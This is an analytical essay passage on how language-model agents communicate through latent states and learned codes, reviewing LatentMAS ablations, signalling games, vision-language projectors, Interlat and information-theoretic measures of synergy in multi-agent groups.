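If the latent thoughts are important to the system's performance, the alignment matrix that turns each one back into an input should be too. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, the 2026 ICML ablation that also tried removing the transfer between agents, replaced the matrix with the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. Accuracy showed no statistically significant drop on any of three benchmarks. On code, a random matrix that stretches vectors by the same amounts as the original, but in different directions, did better than the original. The paper describes the matrix as trained, although Zou and colleagues compute it directly from the model's embedding tables.

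For some models the result follows from the formula. The matrix A is the best fit for turning the output table U into the input table E. Qwen3-4B uses one table for both purposes, so U = E, and apart from the small constant λ,

A = (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹UᵀU ≈ I

The matrix is then already the identity, so replacing it changes nothing. Yang and colleagues confirmed this, finding that the model's average accuracy was 72.9% with the matrix and 73.7% without it.

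Qwen3-8B has separate input and output tables, and a token's rows in the two tables are almost perpendicular on average. No single matrix can turn one table into the other. The best fit leaves an error 0.919 times the size of the input table, so it reproduces only about 16% of the table's squared length. Yang and colleagues raised this model's average accuracy from 64.2% to 81.5% by removing the matrix.

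That is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' report that the conversion improved accuracy on three benchmarks. The two groups' results for the full system also differ. On the coding benchmark MBPP+, Qwen3-8B scored 74.6% in Zou and colleagues' experiments and 26.5% in Yang and colleagues'. According to Cheng and colleagues, the released code leaves the matrix out by default, which may partly explain the discrepancies. If the original experiments used that setting, they would have avoided the damage. Llama-3.2-3B produced incoherent text both with and without the matrix, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a later step that shrinks the model's hidden states about 83-fold.

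The latent thoughts may have content even if the matrix is unimportant, since the identity matrix may carry that content just as well. Yang and colleagues tested the thoughts more directly by replacing them with zeros and leaving the agents' prompts unchanged. Average accuracy was 78.9% for the smaller model and 82.6% for the larger one, both higher than with the original thoughts. Putting noise in the same positions cut the smaller model's accuracy to about 43%, which shows that it does respond to what is there. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, the receiver listens to the latent thoughts, but it gets no useful information from them on these benchmarks.

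The thoughts also seem to lose information as they go on. In Qwen3-8B, a probe trained to identify the subfield of a science question scored 47 out of 100 using the planner's first hidden state, but only 23 using the first 20 states, which include the first. In the text version, the score rose from 44 to 62. A probe with more parameters to fit can do worse for statistical reasons, but the text version's score rose with the same increase in states.

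### Several messages at once

When a replacement test succeeds, it supports the message claim and much of the component claim, because the receiver must have some internal state that depends on the message and shapes its answer. Inferring a state of the whole is much harder, as Gazzaev and colleagues' second task shows. One agent is told which of ten slots was requested. The other has a table with a code for each slot but isn't told which one to look up. To succeed, the first agent has to send the slot number, and the second has to find the code and send it back.

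The agents, both based on the 7-billion-parameter model Dream-7B, got every answer right when messages went in both directions. They scored 9.8% without messages and 10.8% with a single exchange at the end, because by then the second agent could no longer look anything up. When the researchers changed the relevant entry in the table, the first agent gave the new code every time.

At the start, the slot number and the table together determine the code, but neither agent can produce it alone. In this respect the pair resembles Hutchins's navigation team before anyone has plotted the bearings. Nothing in the system can act on the code until the second agent has looked it up, and by then that agent has the code by itself. The replacement test detects the code as it passes between the agents, when Rupert can already explain everything by what each agent represents individually.

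Replacing one message at a time can miss the effect of messages that act together without any component reading all of them, as with the three chutes that close when a majority of the checking agents accepts a claim. If all three agents accept that the batteries are lithium, any one of their votes could come from the wrong parcel and the chute would still close, so each message tested separately would have a pairing effect of zero. Replacing two at once could open the chute and put the parcel on the plane. A thorough test would therefore have to replace every combination of messages, which means 7 tests for three messages and 1,023 for ten.

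The audits of LatentMAS have the opposite limitation. The cache that reaches the last agent contains material from the planner, the critic and the refiner, and in the tests with private facts Cheng and colleagues swapped all of it together. This shows that the last agent used something in the cache. To find out whether the earlier agents' contributions matter only in combination, someone would also have to swap them separately, for instance by joining the planner's part for one parcel to the refiner's part for another.

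## Components trained together

LatentMAS connects copies of a model that nobody trained to exchange caches. In other pipelines, the components learn to work with each other, and a message may then get its meaning only from how the sender and receiver use it. Suppose the reader learns to send a 1 for parcels with lithium batteries, and the checker learns to keep parcels off planes when it receives a 1. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, and another pair of components might use a 0 for the same purpose. The signal's content belongs to the pair, so trained pairs seem a promising place to look for states of the whole.

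### A game with two codes

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in *Convention* (1969), and Brian Skyrms later studied how such codes arise through learning and evolution. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds, here lithium or no lithium, and sends one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts, road or air. Both get 1 if a lithium parcel goes by road or any other parcel goes by air, and 0 otherwise. Their average payoffs are:

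| Sender | Road on A, air on B | Air on A, road on B | Same act on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for lithium, B otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B for lithium, A otherwise | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same signal for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two codes work perfectly, and nothing in the payoffs favours either of them. To see how a pair ends up with one, let p be the probability that the sender uses A for a lithium parcel, and q the probability that it uses A for any other parcel. Let r and s be the probabilities that the receiver chooses road on A and on B. The average payoff is then

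½ + ½(p − q)(r − s)

The sender's lean is p − q and the receiver's is r − s. The payoff is higher when the two leans have the same sign. If the players gradually adjust their probabilities in whatever direction raises the payoff, each player's lean moves towards the sign of the other's. At equal learning rates, the sum of the leans moves away from zero and the difference between them shrinks, so both leans end up with the sign of their initial sum. The code therefore depends on arbitrary starting weights. If the sender starts with a lean of 0.1 and the receiver with −0.04, the sum is 0.06 and A comes to stand for lithium. If the receiver starts at −0.3 instead, the sum is −0.2 and B comes to stand for lithium.

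A pair can also fail to develop any code. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, note that games of this type have equilibria with precise language, vague language and no language. When the states are equally likely, a slight bias in the sender's signals or the receiver's responses is enough for the players to start communicating. But if only one parcel in ten contains lithium, a receiver that sends everything by air already scores 0.9. It gains from choosing road on a signal only if that signal is more than nine times as likely for a lithium parcel as for any other. Until the receiver responds to signals, the sender has no reason to change how it uses them.

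If a sender from a pair that uses A for lithium is connected to a receiver from a pair that uses B, every parcel goes the wrong way, although both components work exactly as before. The meaning of A therefore depends on both components. This does not give the pair a whole-level state, because the sender has seen in every round whether the parcel contains lithium, and its own state carries all the information in the signal. The code belongs to the pair jointly, but it is a lasting fact about how they are set up and carries no information about the current parcel.

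### Early experiments with neural networks

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) had deep networks develop their own codes. One task was a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light bulb. The prisoners cannot talk, but the one in the room can switch the bulb on or off and announce that every prisoner has been there. The networks received a reward of 1 for a true announcement and −1 for a false one. Foerster and colleagues measured reward as a share of the highest average reward possible for players who knew the true state.

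With three prisoners, all four versions of Foerster and colleagues' training methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes and did much better than networks with no bulb to switch. From a sample of 1,000 episodes, the researchers worked out that after the second day the bulb showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. A prisoner on a first visit who learns that two others have been there can announce that all three have visited. That prisoner has both facts, so this is another case where one component ends up with all the information needed.

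The more successful method, DIAL, trains the sender using the receiver's error, which passes back through the channel to adjust the sender's weights. Messages are real numbers during training, but in use each becomes a single bit, depending on whether the number is above zero. Adding noise to the channel during training separated the numbers into two clusters, so converting them to bits lost little information. In another task, each of two networks saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after receiving four one-bit messages. DIAL produced a binary code for the digits, while learning by trial and error failed.

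The payoff formula helps explain the failure. While the receiver responds to both signals in the same way, they earn the sender the same average reward, so the sender can't learn by trial and error which one to send. Foerster and colleagues show that DIAL's corrections need not cancel out in this way, because they also depend on what the receiver saw and did in each case.

Lazaridou and colleagues trained two networks, a sender and a receiver, to play the signalling game with photographs. Both saw the same two images, of different objects, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and both networks received a reward of 1 if the receiver picked the right image. They succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the 463 kinds of object by the symbol the sender used most for each, and measured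 purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. Purity was at most 46%, 27 percentage points above chance. One type of sender used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things.

To encourage symbols for concepts, the researchers then showed the two networks different pictures of the same objects, for example a Chihuahua to the sender and a Boston terrier to the receiver. They report a small increase in purity, but chance purity also changed, and the margin over chance fell in three of the four comparable set-ups, from 23 to 21 points in the one with the most varied symbols. They had more success with a more direct approach, in which the sender also learned the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object. People who saw its word and the two images picked the right one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the sender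 produced "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, all ten people chose correctly.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games and computed how similar each network's internal vectors were for every pair of images. They then correlated the sender's list of similarities with the receiver's. In sender-receiver pairs that learned the first game, the two lists correlated at 0.98, but each correlated at only 0.33 with the similarities between the input images. In the few sender-receiver pairs that failed, the lists correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with the input (0.58 and 0.42). In a successful sender, the similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

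Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks trained on the first game still succeeded 95% of the time, and those trained with different pictures 87%, so success at the game did not show that the messages named concepts. This result doesn't rule out concepts, since a person who sorts photographs by species could also sort noise by brightness. But successful training also made the sender's internal representations of pictures of the same concept less alike, which is hard to reconcile with a code for concepts. And when the target and the other noise image were swapped, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols seem to have marked a comparison between the two images, something like "the one with more of this".

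A sender can make such a comparison only if it sees both images. *ReferentialGym* (2020), a framework for building these games, distinguishes this version from one in which the sender sees only the target.

Above-chance purity is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the networks received the images as features from a vision model trained to classify objects. Similar objects had similar features, so almost any code based on the features would group some of them together. In a follow-up, *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), Lazaridou and others acknowledged that such inputs already encode the objects and their properties, and also had agents play from raw pixels. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) tests how changing the agents' visual processing affects their code.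 In their work on positive listening, Lowe and colleagues added that a code may exist without any receiver using it.

### Translating a learned code

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed a general way to put learned messages into English. They count two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. The belief that message z supports about situation x follows from Bayes' rule:

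β(x | z) ∝ p(z | x) · p(x)

Here p(z | x) is how often the sender produces z in situation x. The best translation is the human phrase whose belief distribution diverges least from the message's, averaged over the situations where the message occurs. Andreas and colleagues prove that if this divergence is at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rational listener who hears the translation loses at most √(2D) in average reward.

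Suppose signal A makes lithium 90% likely and the closest English phrase makes it 80% likely. D is then about 0.037 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.27, although a listener choosing between road and air would make the same choice after either message. They tested the method on two games about describing images and on a driving game in which two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection. The method did better than a standard translation criterion at letting players who use different languages cooperate and at predicting the speaker's state.

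The method always returns the nearest phrase, even when none is close. A symbol for "more of this low-level property than the other image" would still be translated as some English word, and only the size of the divergence would reveal the bad fit. The method also works out an ideal listener's beliefs from how the sender uses its messages, without accounting for how the actual listener responds. If the checker ignored the reader's signals, the dictionary would still translate them.

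### Pictures in a language model's input

Many current systems have a learned interface between components that were trained separately. A *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images, typically has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector. A *projector*, often a small network, converts these vectors to the format of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, along with the question's text. If the dispatcher were a model of this kind, it could check a photograph of the parcel's label for a battery symbol itself.

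Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens: Revealing Highly Interpretable Visual Tokens in LLMs* (a different paper from Yang and colleagues' audit of LatentMAS), built nine such systems from three encoders and three language models. They showed each system images with captions and adjusted the projector to make the captions' words more probable, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. As in DIAL, the receiver's errors trained the sender's side of the channel. But the frozen language model cannot adapt to the projector, so the projector has to produce something that the model already responds to. Similarly, fixing the receiver's lean at 1 in the signalling game leaves a payoff of ½ + ½(p − q), so only one of the two codes works.

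The projector seems to produce vectors that resemble words the language model has already partly processed in context. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the language model's input embeddings, with its output table, and with its hidden states for words in about three million image captions. They counted a token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of its five nearest matches described the patch or something else in the image. Averaged over 15 systems and all the layers they studied, 32% of visual tokens were interpretable when compared with the input embeddings, 24% with the output table and 68% with the hidden states. A patch showing a church tower, for example, matched the hidden state for "clocks" in a caption about a large tower. Visual tokens entering the language model were often already closest to text hidden states from around layers 8 to 16.

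The 68% depends on a generous standard, since one related match in five is enough. The same standard gave far lower scores for the other two comparisons, so the judge was not accepting everything. The 68% is also an average over systems that differed widely, with 86% for one ready-made system, Molmo-7B, and only 33 to 35% for two larger ones. Scores are much lower on stricter tests. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, checked whether tokens inside the outline of an object had the object's label among their five nearest input embeddings. About 2% did on entering the language model, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reads visual tokens at the last layer through the full vocabulary, and a correct object name came first for 2.03% of them and among the first thirty for 21.72%. Visual tokens rarely correspond to an object's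 name, but many carry related content that single words capture badly.

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they found affects the system's answers, and their results give a reason not to assume that it does. Tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, were about as interpretable as those from the other two encoders, but captions from systems with DINOv2 scored 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for systems with the other encoders.

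Fan and colleagues deleted visual tokens, which came closer to testing whether the language model uses them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 40% of visual tokens were nearly the same for every image. Some of these attracted attention but carried nothing specific to the image. Fan and colleagues call the rest, about 30% of all tokens, dead. Removing the dead tokens raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, and nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involve locating objects. Removing the same number of the other tokens lowered the score to 50.1. The language model evidently uses some of the tokens that vary with the image, though the lower score doesn't show which part of their content it used.

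A single useful token can carry several facts. When Fan and colleagues fitted an object into one patch, the system recognised six objects and gave the right colour and number for five of them. When they changed the background colour behind a character, the system's answers tended to follow the background. They also retrained the system so that visual tokens skipped the first few layers of the language model. The version in which tokens entered at the fifth layer scored slightly higher on average than the original, which fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that the projector's output corresponds to the language model's middle layers.

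### Teaching the receiver: Interlat

A projector learns to suit its receiver. In Interlat, the system in which one agent sends another the hidden states of a plan, the receiver learns first. The sender is an ordinary instruction-tuned model that stays as it is, and Du and colleagues train the receiver and its adapter to act on the sender's vectors. Their training objective has three parts:

L = L_task + λ_S · L_sep + λ_A · L_align

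The first term rewards correct actions. The second rewards the receiver for predicting different words when the message comes from another task, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The third keeps the receiver's predictions close to those that the written plan would produce, which stops it from satisfying the second term by changing its words in useless ways. This also ties the code to English, since the receiver learns to respond to the vectors roughly as it would to the plan.

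For about 2,000 training steps the receiver hardly distinguished the right messages from the wrong ones, and then it improved abruptly. To make learning easier, Du and colleagues replaced a varying share of each message with the embeddings of the plan's own words. Success on familiar household tasks fell from 70.5% to 33.1% without this replacement, to 4.1% without the adapter, and to 58.8% without the separation term. They attribute the last drop to the receiver not using the message.

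To check that the trained receiver uses what it gets, they replaced its messages in several ways. These are its success rates in per cent:

| Message | Qwen2.5-7B, familiar | Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar | Llama-3.1-8B, familiar | Llama-3.1-8B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the right task | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| From another task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Random, with the right message's mean and covariance | 65.7 | 64.9 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
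| None | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 |

Messages from another task lowered success in every column, by 3.5 to 9 points. This control is partly circular, because training had rewarded the receiver for responding differently to mismatched messages, and it might have learned to do badly with them. The last row makes that less likely, because receivers did about as well with the wrong messages as with no message, or better, and the right messages helped in all four columns.

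The random messages are more of a problem. Du and colleagues conclude that the receiver relies on structure beyond the mean and covariance of the vectors. The Llama results support this, but on unfamiliar tasks the Qwen receiver succeeded only two fewer times with random vectors than with the real message. The random vectors kept the real message's mean, which may identify the kind of task even though the steps of the plan are gone. Setting the mean to zero as well lowered success to 61.9%, the same as with a message from another task. So this receiver may have used mainly the gist of the plan. However, this explanation doesn't fit all the results, because a different scrambling that also preserved the mean and covariance gave 63.7% on unfamiliar tasks but only 57.9% on familiar ones.

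Du and colleagues shortened the messages to as few as eight vectors by training the sender instead of the receiver, which they froze. On familiar tasks, eight learned vectors gave 66.4%, compared with 64.0% for the first eight of the original vectors. But on unfamiliar tasks, the eight learned vectors gave 60.5%, less than the 62.2% with no message.

They also designed three-agent versions that can be trained end to end. In one, a strategist sends 32 vectors to a compiler, which refines them for the agent that acts. In the other, an explorer and a critic send vectors in parallel, and the adapter merges them. With a half-billion-parameter model, the chain succeeded on 59.4% of unfamiliar tasks and the parallel version on 60.8%, compared with 57.5% for two agents. In the parallel version, the explorer's proposals and the critic's constraints start in separate components. Those components may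 jointly hold information before the adapter merges their vectors, but the success rates are not enough to determine whether they do.

### Copies that already share a code

When one copy of a model passes its cache to another, neither copy needs training to interpret the other's internal representations. Liu lists a shared latent space among the conditions under which passing latent states tends to work better than passing text, and copies of the same model already share one. The caches in LatentMAS acquired their role during the model's original training, before any copies were connected.

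Whether components can exchange partners depends on how they were trained. If two firms run the same frozen model, either firm's planner can send its cache to the other's critic and nothing changes. Two projectors trained for the same encoder and frozen language model are also interchangeable, because each has learned to suit that model. But two pairs that each developed a code from scratch may have settled on opposite codes, as in the signalling game, and then could not exchange partners. Interlat's receivers are an intermediate case. A Llama receiver succeeded on 71.4% of unfamiliar tasks when trained on messages from a Qwen model and 70.9% when trained on messages from a Llama model, so it could learn a code from either family about equally well. It would presumably need retraining if the sender changed.

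A shared history can get content across better than joint training does. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the frozen copies in LatentMAS passed on private facts far better than the trained fuser in Cache-to-Cache did. Joint training changes how much of the system an engineer has to examine to find out what a message means. One copy of the model may be enough to interpret a LatentMAS cache. If a pair has its own code, the engineer can learn from the sender's behaviour which parcels go with signal A, but has to look at the receiver to learn that A keeps them off the plane.

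## Measuring information held only jointly

Information theory offers a more direct way than success rates to find out what two components, such as Interlat's explorer and critic, hold only jointly. Mutual information, Yetman's measure of how much a state reveals about a fact, extends easily to several sources. If X₁ and X₂ are the states of two components and Y is the fact of interest, an observer who sees both states learns

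I(X₁, X₂; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X₁, X₂)

bits about Y. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing this total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is *redundant* information, which either component gives by itself. Un₁ and Un₂ are *unique* information, which only one of them gives. Syn is *synergy*, information that the two give only together. If the reader and the checker have both received the invoice, their information about the batteries is redundant. If only the reader has received it, the information is unique to the reader.

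The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or. Two agents each hold a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Y is whether the bits differ.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Knowing only agent 1's bit leaves a 50% chance that the two bits differ, so I(X₁; Y) = 0, and the same is true for agent 2. Knowing both bits settles whether they differ, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit. The redundant and unique information are both zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

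Most cases are less clear-cut, such as the narrower aviation rule, which bars a parcel if its batteries are lithium and exceed a size limit. Suppose one agent knows whether the batteries are lithium, another knows whether they exceed the limit, and each condition holds for half of all parcels, independently of the other. Together the agents have all 0.81 bits about whether the rule bars the parcel. Each alone has 0.31 bits, because the parcel is allowed if the agent's condition fails and has even odds of being barred if it holds. Subtracting both agents' shares from the total leaves 0.19 bits, but if their shares are the same information, this subtracts it twice, and the synergy is 0.5 bits. The mutual information values don't determine which figure is correct, because they give only three equations for the four unknown parts.

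We therefore need a definition of redundancy. For each possible outcome, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, then average over outcomes. In the battery example, this gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies a different measure to the same logical "and": the most that anyone could learn about Y from a signal that reveals nothing about either agent's own fact. One such signal shows only whether the two facts agree, and it gives 0.31 bits of information about Y.

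Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, found a more serious problem with Williams and Beer's measure. If two agents each hold an independent random bit and Y is the list of both bits, the agents share no information, so the redundancy should be zero. But each agent reveals one bit about Y, and because the measure compares only how much each agent reveals, it gives one bit of redundancy. The total is two bits, so it must also give one bit of synergy. Harder and colleagues require that when Y is a list like this, the redundancy equal the mutual information between the agents, which is zero here, and this removes the synergy as well.

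### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to a guessing game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues had developed for people. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must sum to a hidden target. After each round, every agent gets the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". The agents exchange no messages, cannot see each other's guesses and do not know the size of the group.

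The game is hard for agents that think alike. On the paper's project page, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents with a target of 55. If they all guess 5, the sum is too low, and if they all guess 6, it is too high, so the group swings back and forth. It can succeed if five guess 5 and five guess 6. In 7,150 preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

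This group is a pipeline only in a loose sense, since all an agent receives from the others is a single piece of feedback on their sum. But the group acts through ten components at once, so the argument against whole-level states at the last step of a chain does not apply to it. That argument concerns chains that end in a single dispatcher.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt (named for reasoning about what others think) kept the personas and also told agents to consider what the others might guess and adapt their guesses to complement the group. If agents in this condition complemented one another, they were therefore doing something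 they had been told to aim for, though nobody assigned them roles.

Riedl recorded each guess as its deviation from an equal share of the target, xᵢ,ₜ for agent i in round t. The group's error Vₜ is the sum of the ten deviations. After sorting every value into two bins, high and low, Riedl computed three scores. The *whole-minus-parts criterion* asks whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up:

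S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

*Pairwise synergy* is the Syn term for two agents' current guesses, with both agents' next guesses as the target:

I(xᵢ,ₜ, xⱼ,ₜ; (xᵢ,ₜ₊₁, xⱼ,ₜ₊₁)) = Unᵢ + Unⱼ + Redᵢⱼ + Synᵢⱼ

The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. The *triplet gain* is what three agents reveal about the group's next error beyond what the best two of them reveal:

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂)

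Here I₃ is the mutual information between the three agents' guesses and Vₜ₊₁, and I₂ is the same quantity for two of the three. Riedl again took the median, over 120 triplets.

Short records make all such scores unreliable and tend to inflate mutual information, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which preserves the sum but destroys any consistent roles. The other keeps each round's ten guesses together but reorders the rounds in blocks of two, which breaks up the sequence of play. A group's p-value depends on how many shuffled versions score as high as the real one. Riedl pooled the p-values with Fisher's method and, in a separate test, subtracted the median shuffled score from each group's real score and checked whether the corrected scores tended to be above zero.

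About 3.5% of individual groups had p-values below 0.05 on the whole-minus-parts criterion, but the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ in every condition. Pairwise synergy was significant in about 32% of groups (37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas, and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt), and the triplet gain was significant in about 20%. Agents differed from each other more consistently with personas than in the plain condition, and most consistently with the theory-of-mind prompt. The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

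Riedl's case for stable coordination under the theory-of-mind prompt rests largely on I₃, which was higher with that prompt than in the other conditions. Riedl and Rosas report that I₃ divided by the entropy of the group's error was indistinguishable from zero with the other two prompts. But a group can be predictable without being well coordinated. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents mostly swung between too high and too low and solved only about 10% of games, yet I₃ was significant in 15.8% of these groups, compared with 2% of GPT-4.1 groups.

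The triplet gain was near zero in the theory-of-mind condition and significantly lower than with the plain prompt. So where coordination was most stable, two agents predicted the group's next error about as well as three. The gains in the other conditions are hard to interpret. G₃ is part of I₃, so if three agents predict no more than in shuffled data, a gain above the shuffled level suggests that pairs predict less than they do in shuffled data. A positive gain also doesn't have to be synergy, because the third agent adds something to the best pair if each of the three contributes unique information.

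### A strong pooled result from weak single results

If there were no effect and the shuffled data were a fair comparison, about 30 of the 600 groups would have had p-values below 0.05, but only about 21 did. Riedl does not explain in the appendix how the pooled result can then be so strong, but the arithmetic of Fisher's method limits the possible explanations. The method adds up −2 ln p over all groups and calculates how often a total at least that large would occur by chance.

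The 21 significant groups are very unlikely to explain the low pooled p-value. With 1,000 shuffles, the lowest p-value a group can properly receive is about 0.001. If all 21 had reached it and the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the pooled p-value would be about 0.09. This assumes that no group entered the calculation with a p-value of exactly zero, which would make the pooled p-value zero too. The low pooled p-value must therefore come from the groups that were not significant. They need only lean slightly in one direction, since 600 p-values spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.5 would give a pooled p-value below 10⁻²⁰ even with no significant groups.

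Riedl's table of corrected scores fits this explanation. More than three quarters of the groups scored above their shuffled median, and the median difference was 0.19 bits. After Riedl removed linear trends from the guesses, the median difference fell to 0.07 bits, and more than a quarter of the groups scored below zero.

A weak but real effect could raise most groups' scores slightly, but it would normally also push more than 5% of groups past the threshold, and fewer than 5% passed it. The shuffled scores probably vary more than the real ones, so few groups stand out. Some general difference between real and shuffled play probably keeps most groups slightly above the middle. That difference could be synergy, or just the back-and-forth that shuffling the rounds interrupts. Results for another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, add to the doubt. Its pooled test found no significant effect (p = 0.66),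 but the corrected scores of the same groups were clearly above zero in the persona and theory-of-mind conditions (p < 0.0001 in both).

### Bins, baselines and the copying problem

The corrected scores avoid the puzzle about pooling, but which prompts pass depends on how Riedl processed the data. The table shows p-values from testing whether the corrected scores exceed zero. The baseline in the third row is a group of agents that each run a mechanical binary search.

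| Score | Bins | Removed first | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise synergy | 2 | Linear trend | Significant | Significant | 0.099 |
| Pairwise synergy | 3 | Linear trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy | 3 | Binary-search baseline | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Whole minus parts | 2 | Linear trend | < 10⁻¹⁵ | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |
| Whole minus parts | 3 | Linear trend | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

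Riedl attributes the 0.991 to sparse data and considers the binary-search baseline the stricter test, because it removes what agents would do if they followed the feedback independently. That may be right, but 0.025 is modest evidence when other reasonable analyses give contrary results. Limiting the whole-minus-parts analysis to the first ten rounds also left only the theory-of-mind condition significant (p = 0.028), but with a limit of fifteen rounds the plain condition was significant too. These results don't fully support the claim on Riedl's project page that both emergence measures are significantly elevated under the theory-of-mind prompt.

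The choice of redundancy measure also matters. When Riedl replaced Williams and Beer's measure with the smaller of the two agents' total mutual informations, and changed the correction for small samples, the share of groups with significant pairwise synergy fell from 32% to 20%.

Both redundancy measures have the problem that Harder and colleagues identified, and pairwise synergy is especially prone to it because its target is a list of both agents' next guesses. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each stays on its current side, high or low, 90% of the time. Each agent's current guess then gives 0.53 bits of information about its own next guess and none about the other's. Both measures count 0.53 bits as redundant and therefore also report 0.53 bits of false synergy. Comparing the results with shuffled data doesn't reveal the error, because shuffling breaks up the agents' habits and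 the real data still score higher. Removing trends or the binary-search baseline helps only with the habits that those corrections capture.

The Llama-3.1-8B groups suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Their pooled test for pairwise synergy was highly significant, but those for the whole-minus-parts criterion and the triplet gain were not significant. Riedl concludes that most of the apparent emergence in these groups was spurious and came from each agent's coupling to its own past.

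The evidence that synergy helped groups win is also limited. Riedl measured synergy in the first ten rounds, because failing groups play longer and have more time to develop structure. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their combination did (p = 0.014). The theory-of-mind prompt's indirect effect on success through synergy was just short of significant (p = 0.053), and success rates were similar in all three conditions.

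### Should claims of emergence rest on such measures?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This condition is stricter than common usage, since researchers often call a system emergent when a team outperforms its members or a model has an ability that nobody can trace to one part. A claim that a system meets the condition could be shown to be false, and researchers studying attention heads, teams of agents or human-AI collaboration could compare their results.

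Riedl and Rosas argue that ordinary mutual information is not enough, because simpler measures mix synergy with redundancy, as the subtraction in the battery example did when it gave 0.19 bits. They also defend applying one theory to both attention heads and human teams, despite the differences between them, because the shared predictions can be tested. They do not want to replace existing measures, and they think the vocabulary is useful even where nobody can compute the full decomposition.

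The number of parts in the decomposition grows so fast that the calculation becomes intractable at six sources, and Riedl's groups had ten. Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory leaves researchers to decide what counts as a part, which target to use, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy. Some properties people want from a redundancy measure are incompatible, so no measure is best for every purpose. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking results with a second measure that can disagree with the first. The two measures Riedl used cannot disagree about a pair of independent agents whose habits are equally strong.

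The whole-minus-parts criterion can mislead whether the score is negative or positive. If ten agents all hold the same bit and that bit settles the outcome, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the shared bit ten times. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat negative scores as inconclusive. They also warn that when the individual terms are close to zero, a positive score may reflect the chosen summary of the group more than synergy. In the guessing game, each agent contributes only about a tenth of the sum, so its guess may be a poor predictor of the next error even if the sum is a good one.

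The best evidence discussed here that synergy affects performance comes from inside single models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that pairs of attention heads had the most synergy in a model's middle layers, and that untrained networks lacked this pattern. Removing synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. But these results concern heads within one language model. If synergy among its parts makes something a whole, then a single model in the pipeline, such as the checker, is already a whole, and it remains open whether the pipeline is one too.

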